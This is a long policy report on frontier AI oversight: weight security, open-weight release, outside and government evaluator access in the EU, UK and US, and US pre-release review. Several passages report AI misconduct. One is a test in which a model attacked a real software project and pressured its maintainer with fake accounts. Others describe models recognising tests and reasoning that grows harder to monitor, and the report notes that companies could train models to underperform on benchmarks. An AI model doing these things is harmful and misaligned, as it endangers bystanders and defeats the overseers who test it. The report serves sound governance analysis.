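Limiting how fast data can leave a network gives the security team a much better chance of noticing the theft of a model. A thief could copy an 800-gigabyte model in a little over two hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need about three months at 100 kilobytes a second.

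A company can replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, and can introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. The duty continues until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them, so it still covers a model that customers can no longer use if it remains on the company's servers.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A criminal would have little reason to steal the weaker model when a better one is free. But this exemption means the commitment may cover a model for only about half a year after its release, if downloadable models catch up in other abilities as quickly as they have in cyber performance. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of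 closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A signatory's duty to protect an older model could end when a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as DeepSeek, publishes a better one. The Code doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths. If a closed model is worse at hacking than a downloadable one but better at designing pathogens, its theft could still be dangerous, so a company would be unwise to rely on an average score.

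California's SB 53 is much less specific. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it does not define an attacker or list protective measures. Leaving one copy of the weights unencrypted may therefore break the rules only if the developer had promised to encrypt every copy. Security redactions can also make weak promises harder for outsiders to spot.

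### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their weights deliberately, which the EU and California both allow even for frontier models. The EU exempts many open-source models from documentation duties, but the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made clear that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing the weights of such a model ends the developer's duty to secure them, but none of its other duties. California's security requirement likewise applies to unreleased weights, and the state has no separate safety standard for models that anyone can download.

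Measure 5.1 requires a company to take its release strategy into account. Most of the safeguards the measure gives as examples work poorly on a model that users can download, because users can run it without the company's filters or retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, and the company can no longer limit who has access. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

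Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising, because the model may never learn what an attacker wants to know. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found that this was effective for open-weight protein models, without much loss of other abilities. But the protection did not necessarily last after further training, so a determined user might be able to restore what the developer had left out.

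A company that publishes a model's weights also cannot correct a mistake, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Before publishing, it should evaluate the model almost as if it had no safeguards, and leave a margin for what years of better tools and retraining could add to the model's capabilities. If the model is in a risk tier for which the company's own framework requires strong safeguards, publishing the weights would be very hard to justify under the Code.

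Companies that publish weights point to real benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to a supplier, and a business doesn't have to worry that the supplier will raise its prices or withdraw the model. Independent researchers can study how the model works instead of relying on what its developer chooses to reveal. Security teams can use the model for legitimate work that a cautious filter would block.

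Supporters also want testers to judge a new release by its marginal risk, as NIST's draft recommends. CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, called in 2024 for comparisons with less capable and open models. It added that many of the most effective defences against misuse belong where an attack would take place. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen orders regardless of whether the customer used an open model, a closed model or a textbook. If such defences are good enough, keeping a model's weights private adds little protection.

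Critics reply that these defences are far from complete and that publication cannot be undone. A hospital with old computers may take years to replace them, while a criminal can use a new model the day it appears. Judging each release by its marginal risk also hides the danger that builds up over many small steps. And the developer decides to publish on behalf of people who have no say in it.

If downloadable models catch up with closed ones within 4 to 7 months, safeguards on a closed model only delay the spread of its abilities, but that delay can be valuable if defenders use it. Software companies can fix many serious flaws in half a year, so holding back a model that is good at hacking could prevent a lot of damage. Half a year is much less useful against a biological threat if the remedy is a new vaccine or worldwide screening of DNA orders. The case for not publishing the weights at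 all is therefore stronger for models with dangerous biological abilities.

As a compromise, the Code suggests keeping the weights private at first and widening access as evidence accumulates. The company can then fix problems and watch for misuse while it still controls the model. However, the safeguards would be in place during this period, so a few months with little misuse may not show much about what others would do once they could remove the safeguards.

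## Access for outside evaluators and government testers

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tasks, the computing budget and when to stop. Because a bad result may delay a very expensive product, even an honest company can find reasons to stop early. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted that developers may be more forgiving of their own systems than outsiders would be, and that auditing in other fields depends on independence.

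Choices that look technical can change a result considerably. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), when OpenAI measured what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model was able to do the task but unwilling. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails 50. It scores 50% by OpenAI's method, 29% if the tester leaves out the refusals, and 20% if the tester counts them as failures. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it, but another company could choose differently.

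### What an outsider needs

Testers can avoid most of this problem if they have a version of the model that rarely refuses. Without one, they can't easily tell whether a model is unable to help an attacker or just refuses to, and the difference matters because an attacker with a good jailbreak can get past refusals.

Evaluators can also use the model's written reasoning, which sometimes indicates that the model has recognised a test. But this evidence may be becoming less reliable. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway.

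Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators need to go beyond "black-box" testing, in which they only send the model inputs and read its replies. One reason is that rare behaviour is hard to find this way. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure". A tester would have to send the request about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing this once. A tester who can read the probability the model gives to every possible next word could see that 1 in 10,000 chance on the first try.

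Outside testers also need to know what was in the training data, because otherwise they can't rule out that the model memorised the answers to their test. They need enough time and computing power to build new tests and run them properly. They also need the freedom to publish what they find, because a company that can refuse permission can stop them from warning anyone else.

Evaluators often get much less than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. They add that the Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

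Companies have good reason to be cautious about outside access, because every extra person with deep access could leak a model or its secrets. Under Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, outside evaluators must have suitable information security and agree to protect any confidential information they need. The company can also run background checks on evaluators who might gain access to unreleased weights.

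### When the Code requires an outside evaluation

Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model as part of the full assessment before release. The evaluators must know the risk being assessed and have experience testing models. They must be free of the signatory's control and have no financial, operational or management dependence on it.

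The Code doesn't specify how much income from a developer would make a testing organisation dependent on it. An organisation that earns 5% of its income from the developer could probably afford to lose the contract, while one that earns 60% might have to dismiss staff. On paper, both would be separate companies with full control over their conclusions.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one.

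#### A model like one already on the market

The first exemption saves companies from paying for the same test again when they release a smaller or slightly altered version of an existing model. It applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model could be exempt from outside testing for biological weapons and still need it for cyberattacks.

The company first needs a safe reference model. This can be any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or one that has since completed the full assessment, had its risks judged acceptable, and had its Model Report (the confidential report on risks and safeguards) delivered to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, but for a competitor's model the company would need extensive information, including the weights.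 There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass a three-part comparison:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company can disregard minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk.
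- The company knows of no other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

The company must leave a safety margin for gaps in its information and errors in its measurements, and must use the Model Report to justify relying on the exemption.

A company could stretch this test by releasing a series of slightly more capable models. In the earlier example, a risk tier begins when a model completes 60% of a set of laboratory tasks. Suppose an outsider tests a model that completes 48%. The company then releases a model that completes 50%, calls the improvement minor and skips the outside test. Once the AI Office has the Model Report for the new model, that model can serve as the reference for one that completes 52%. The sixth such release reaches the tier, and no outsider has tested anything since the 48% model. The AI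 Office could object that the increases were material together, but it would have to read the reports as a series to notice.

A company could also exempt a much more capable model by using a small benchmark and treating any gap within the margin of error as a tie. If two models each answer about half of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 19,000 questions per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same questions. The word "negligible" in the Code should rule out a 14-point margin, but the Code doesn't set a numerical limit.

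Lightweight tests also tend to use small computing budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do. Two models may therefore perform equally in a small-budget test but very differently for an attacker who can pay for a long run. The company should also compare them at a large budget before it claims the exemption.

A reference model from before July 2025 may never have gone through the Code's assessment. This matters little for new flagships, which would outscore those older models because they are now far behind the frontier. But a company could use an older model as the reference to exempt a small, cheap model that reaches many more people. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

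#### A search that finds nobody

The second exemption exists because few organisations can do this work. The company must start its search early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, that should mean a larger safety margin.

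interface, a European think tank, had recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search failed. The final Code has a search of about that length but adds the exemption for similar models.

A company that wanted its search for outside evaluators to fail could offer unattractive terms, such as a week of access to a heavily filtered model or a confidentiality agreement that no serious researcher would sign. It could also start too late. A search of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting contracts and background checks, so a search that opens a month before release is almost certain to fail. The Code requires "early" efforts but doesn't define "early". A regulator should therefore check what terms the company offered and when, as well as whether it published a call.

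According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office has proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed the idea with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. The participants broadly welcomed it but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. If the office publishes its scores, a company would struggle to claim falsely that it could not find a qualified evaluator when several highly rated organisations were available.

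### Testing after release

Once a model is on sale, Measure 3.5 of the Code also requires the company to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to it, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, which gives researchers it would never have hired at least some chance of access. The protections differ from those before release.

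| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| How evaluators get in | The company appoints them | They apply, and the company selects by published criteria |
| Model version | Adequate access, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | The most capable version on sale, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
| Written reasoning | Where appropriate | Where available |
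| Company's use of test data | No storage or analysis of inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk, with no training on the data without permission |
| Retaliation | No specific ban in the appendix | Banned if the evaluator meets five conditions |

The limits on test data protect the test's validity, because a company that trained its next model on an evaluator's questions could raise the score without making the model safer.

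The ban on retaliation covers both lawsuits and technical measures, such as closing a researcher's account. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. The procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days (six weeks) after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. A company might reasonably argue that publishing any jailbreak increases the risk while it is repairing the flaw, but this argument gets weaker the longer the repair takes.

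California does not require any outside testing. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties, and disclose the extent of their involvement when it releases a model. A developer that involved no outsiders can comply by saying so. But if its framework promises an outside evaluation, it has to carry it out, which gives cautious developers another reason to promise little. In 2024, legislators passed a bill that would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

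### When the Commission tests a model itself

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on evaluators that companies choose. After consulting the AI Board, the Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act when the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. This power applies whether or not the provider has signed the Code.

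The first requests for information, which Mätzler dates to August 2026, could therefore lead to evaluations. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in an interview that the requests went to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to a summary in InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed rules for such evaluations. Under Article 2, the European Commission issues a decision specifying what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for permission to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The access may be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. It must suit the purpose of the evaluation,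 so an inquiry into one jailbreak would not normally justify a copy of every weight. Providers must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and they may be fined for refusing access.

This is much more precise than the Code's "adequate access". A provider could not satisfy a request for weights by offering a chat interface. It also could not slow the service enough to make a long test impossible, because the Commission can set minimum speeds.

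The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the testers' prompts would learn what the Commission suspected, and could block those particular attacks before the evaluation ended. But security teams use the same logs to detect theft. If an intruder gained access through the Commission's connection while logging was off, the provider might not notice. The Commission should keep its own records of the session and have logging switched off only for its own accounts.

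Articles 3 and 4 cover the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, or directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel. Most of the panel's members are academics who serve renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider concerned "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. The provider can object to an appointment by giving reasons, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise later.

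The 12-month rule does not automatically exclude anyone, since the Commission only has to take contracts from that period into account. A strict reading would exclude some of the organisations with the most practical experience, because they have often acquired it by working for developers. Suppose a laboratory tests a model for Google under Appendix 3.5 in March 2027, and the Commission wants its help with an OpenAI model that October. The Google contract falls within the period even though Google is OpenAI's competitor. The Commission may therefore have to choose between an expert with a recent contract and one who has never tested a frontier model. A recent contract with the company under investigation should count against an expert much more heavily than one with its rival.

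Staffing is another constraint, since a right to inspect a model's weights is of little use to an office with nobody free to inspect them. Virkkunen said in the same interview that some models had become so powerful that they were harder to evaluate, and that proper testing takes highly qualified people and enough time.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

When an evaluation begins a few weeks before release, the company has already made most of its important decisions. In late 2026 the AI Office began to examine an alternative called embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, defines it as giving qualified outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The office will hold an online workshop on it in January 2027.

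Embedded evaluators could examine models that the company uses only internally, read its incident records and ask engineers why it dropped a test. They might also notice when staff don't follow the company's written procedures. An outside evaluator working to a deadline with only an account would struggle to learn any of this.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, as Martino Lena notes, and the heads of several other frontier companies had also called for them. More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and a former chief AI officer of the NSA.

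The letter calls for several evaluators in each company, with as much access as senior staff who do comparable work. It says no frontier company should own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and keep their funding even if they report unflattering findings. They should also be free to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that can remove only material such as trade secrets, private data and details that threaten security.

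These conditions are stricter than the Code's, particularly on funding, and harder to meet. An evaluator paid by the company may worry about renewal, whatever the contract says. That pressure would be lower if all developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, but the fund would need an administrator.

Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for a year may come to share their assumptions. The AI Office has listed the question of whether individual evaluators should rotate between companies or observe a cooling-off period. The office also asks how long a company should be able to delay publication, how a report should indicate what the company removed, and who should settle disputes about the scope of an assessment. It has not yet taken a position on any of these questions.

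Hungary has proposed putting permanent EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. A company could not replace a government team with a friendlier one, and the Commission would receive the team's findings directly. But Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission access for a particular evaluation and within a set time, so a permanent team would probably need a new legal basis. Most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, where European officials would almost certainly need the company's consent to work on site, and perhaps the American government's.

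*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. On 1 December the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács called for an international agreement on developing AI safely (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

### How the UK gets access without a law

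Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to access a model before release. Developers give it access voluntarily, a practice that began in November 2023, when governments and leading companies at Bletchley Park agreed to cooperate on testing new models. The American programme also relies mainly on developers' consent.

The British institute gets access largely because it is good at testing, and developers gain more from letting in a more skilled team. A statement on the European Commission's safety chapter, by the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter, cites the institute as an example even though it has no regulation to enforce. The institute used its own head-hunters, made recruiting trips to California and paid technical staff much more than government usually does. It hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

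Relying on a developer's consent also has limits. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Only days later, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators. Whatever the reason, the institute had no power to require access. It could test the public version later like any other customer, but it would not get a version without safeguards or a chance to influence the release.

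The institute doesn't have this problem with models that anyone can download. Its cyber results described earlier cover both closed models, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and downloadable ones, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. An institute that depends on permission may therefore know the most about models from the most cooperative or open developers, and the least about a secretive company's best model.

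A statute could close that gap. In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but the UK still has no law that requires them to submit a model for testing. Compulsory access could make early tests less useful if companies responded by sending lawyers instead of engineers, because much of the help that testers need, such as a quick explanation of a strange result, is hard to compel. If the institute had a legal right to access but rarely used it and normally relied on voluntary cooperation, it might keep most of the companies' goodwill.

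### A government test that reached a real project

In July 2026, one of the institute's own tests of cyber abilities went wrong. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running with internet access and without its cyber safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says no harm resulted.

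The institute then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, although the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The model could evidently recognise the harm and still cause it, so a warning in the instructions is not enough to prevent an attack.

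Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and the institute cannot easily tell how much.

The test was dangerous partly because it met conditions that evaluators ask for. They want the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide its abilities, and a realistic setting, so that it behaves as it would in use. A live internet connection makes the setting realistic, but it also lets the model reach people who never agreed to take part. Testers could use a simulated internet, allow connections only to approved addresses, or have a person approve every message that leaves the test. Any of these would have made it much harder for the model to reach the maintainer, but each also slows the test or makes it easier for a model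 to recognise.

The European rules barely address this danger. Articles 2 to 4 of the European Commission's regulation require experts to keep a provider's information secure, but not to stop the model they are testing from attacking somebody else's computer. The Commission can set conditions when it requests access, which could include containment. It would have good reason to require this before connecting a model with few safeguards to the internet, because the provider's usual filters and logs may be switched off at the Commission's request.

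## The United States' review of models before release

Federal officials, like British officials, mostly need a developer's consent to test a model before release. But in June 2026, they used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### From a reporting duty to voluntary agreements

The closest thing to a federal testing requirement was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, how they protected model weights and what their red teams had found. This applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted. Developers could choose their own tests, and the order gave officials no power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human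 Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

Federal testing survived because it depended on agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the first two by August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name and a more "pro-innovation" mission. CAISI then renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

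Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. The agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testing can take place in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

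By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that nobody outside the companies and the government had seen. The announcement does not list the models or the findings, so outsiders can't tell how many evaluations led a company to change anything. It refers to "voluntary product improvements" and does not mention any power to delay a release.

### What the June order sets up

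Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026 but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that he signed a narrower version on 2 June. Section 3 of the signed order, EO 14409, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework for working with developers.

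The classified cyber benchmark sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's assessment.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", rather than before the public launch. Trusted partners are organisations that the developer and the government choose together for early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

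A developer that wants its partners to have a model on 1 March 2027 could therefore give the government access from 30 January. If the partners then have exclusive early access for four weeks, the public gets the model on 29 March, 58 days after the government did. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

This sequence is sensible because it can let a hospital's software supplier use a model to find and fix flaws before criminals use it to exploit them. Section 2 of the order therefore directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE.

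The order divides the work on the benchmark and the framework among several bodies:

| Body | Role under section 3 |
|---|---|
| NSA, for the Secretary of War | Helps lead the work; its director makes the determination on covered models |
| Treasury | Helps lead the work |
| CISA, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Helps lead the work; its director advises on the determination |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on the design and on the determination |
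| President's science and technology assistant | Advises on the design and on the determination |
| NIST, for the Secretary of Commerce | Advises on the design |

Although CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, the order does not mention it. CAISI can contribute through its parent agency, NIST, but has no formal role in choosing which models the government reviews.

The order also does not specify what happens if the reviewers find something alarming. It sets no pass mark, provides no procedure for extending the 30 days and does not require the developer to fix the problem. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

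Two clauses at the end of the order weaken its assurance that the scheme is voluntary. Section 5(a) preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that felt coerced therefore could not sue over a breach of the order alone, and would have to show that officials had broken some other law.

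### Two restrictions in one month

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access to both models worldwide. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a non-profit group's filing in a lawsuit over government records. According to the complaint, officials had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

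The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. A company that can't check every user's nationality within ninety minutes has little choice but to block all users.

The government acted because of the cybersecurity jailbreak described earlier. A few organisations that the government called trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first. According to Protect Democracy, officials have not published the organisations' names or the criteria for choosing them. The bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

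On 26 June, during the suspension, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration gave the company a "green light" for a broad release, according to news reporting quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

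Neither restriction came from the voluntary framework, because the agencies did not finish it until August. Anthropic received a legal directive. OpenAI received a request that it could in principle have refused, but it had just seen its main competitor lose its best models in an afternoon.

A calculation with invented figures shows why a request can be enough to delay a release. Suppose a twelve-day delay would cost a developer $60 million, while a sudden suspension after launch would cost $300 million because customers had already built products on the model. Accepting the delay is cheaper on average if the developer thinks refusing has more than a 20% chance (60/300) of leading to a suspension. Agreeing can therefore be cheaper even if the developer thinks the government would probably do nothing.

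A developer that doesn't know the government's criteria also has to guess p, and a cautious one will guess high. Going to court may not help much, since a suspension of less than three weeks can be over before a judge decides the case.

### Is this a licensing system?

People who usually disagree about regulation have said that the programme is mandatory in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order established a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor the result could be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

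In a true licensing system, a company may not release a product until an official approves it. American law contains no such ban on AI models. Just Security, a legal journal, agrees with Ball and Frazier that the administration could not create such a ban on its own authority, and expects courts would quickly block an attempt. A government can withdraw a dangerous product without licensing every product. American carmakers, for example, certify their own vehicles, and the safety regulator can order a recall of defective ones.

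The action against Fable 5 looks more like a recall. Anthropic had already released the model when officials restricted it over a particular weakness, and they lifted the restriction after the company dealt with the problem. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

GPT-5.6 fits the critics' description much better. The government restricted the model before the public had it, and OpenAI waited for permission to go further. A licence seems unlikely to have added much beyond the protections that usually come with one. Licence applicants normally know the criteria, get a decision by a deadline and can appeal. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI had any of these protections.

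The disagreement is therefore more about how the government should be able to block a release than about whether it should ever have that power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", but agreed with Anthropic that officials should have the power to stop unsafe deployments. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, officials could still act within hours, but they would have to give their reasons, and a company could challenge them.

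### What the government has stopped publishing

In June, administration officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

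In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna said that CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). He also asked why the office had no permanent leader, although NIST had quoted a director, Chris Fall, three months earlier.

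The post was still vacant in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By then, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders now get fewer test results, though they have more reason to want them if the White House both influences the testers and decides what happens to a model.

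The office still publishes on methods. In late November it asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Developers can learn from such drafts how the office thinks they should test a model, but the drafts do not give the public the results of the office's own tests.

### A finished framework that few people have read

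On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but would not say what it contained. The official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the text with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

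Most of what the public knows about the text comes from unnamed people at or near those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the text defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. During the government's review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

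A nearly finished model gives testers a better idea of what customers will get. But the later the test, the more expensive it is for a company to act on a bad result, especially if it has already announced a launch date.

The framework excludes open models and provides that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Their risk would be a reason to include them, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Officials seem to have noticed the problem. In *SCOOP*, Mitchell (2026) reported for the Daily Signal that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

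Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued on 1 September after the agencies produced nothing. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on.

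By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, but officials had redacted almost all of the text. In the blog post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) could extract little beyond the names of two senior officials involved in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement later that month. But in the autumn, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, reported that the office withheld all 30 records, partly on national security grounds.

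### What should stay secret?

There are strong reasons to keep the benchmark secret. To test whether a model can break into a well-defended network, testers need realistic targets, some of which may contain unfixed flaws. Publishing them would help attackers. It would also spoil the test, because the tasks would end up in training data and later models might solve them from memory.

A developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail the tasks in a published benchmark while keeping the underlying ability. Even knowing only the threshold could tempt a company to adjust its model until it scored just below it.

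These arguments do not apply to most of the framework. Publishing the rules on who chooses trusted partners, or how long officials have to reach a decision, would not help an attacker or give a model anything useful to memorise. Protect Democracy says it is asking only for the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access, not for the classified benchmark or the thresholds. Some of that material may contain trade secrets or details of how companies guard unreleased models, but officials could redact those passages. The European Commission has published its rules on access to models and the appointment of experts, and it can still withhold its tests from the provider.

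Secrecy most obviously harms companies outside the meetings. A start-up that doesn't know what counts as state of the art can't tell whether to allow for a review in its launch plans. Semafor reported concern in the industry that such companies would stay out of the programme because they knew too little about it, which would leave the government with fewer models to examine. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

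Secrecy also makes decisions hard to challenge. Congress can't assess a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and a court can't easily review a decision if nobody knows the criteria. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, quoted Representative Lori Trahan arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put federal oversight in a civilian agency.

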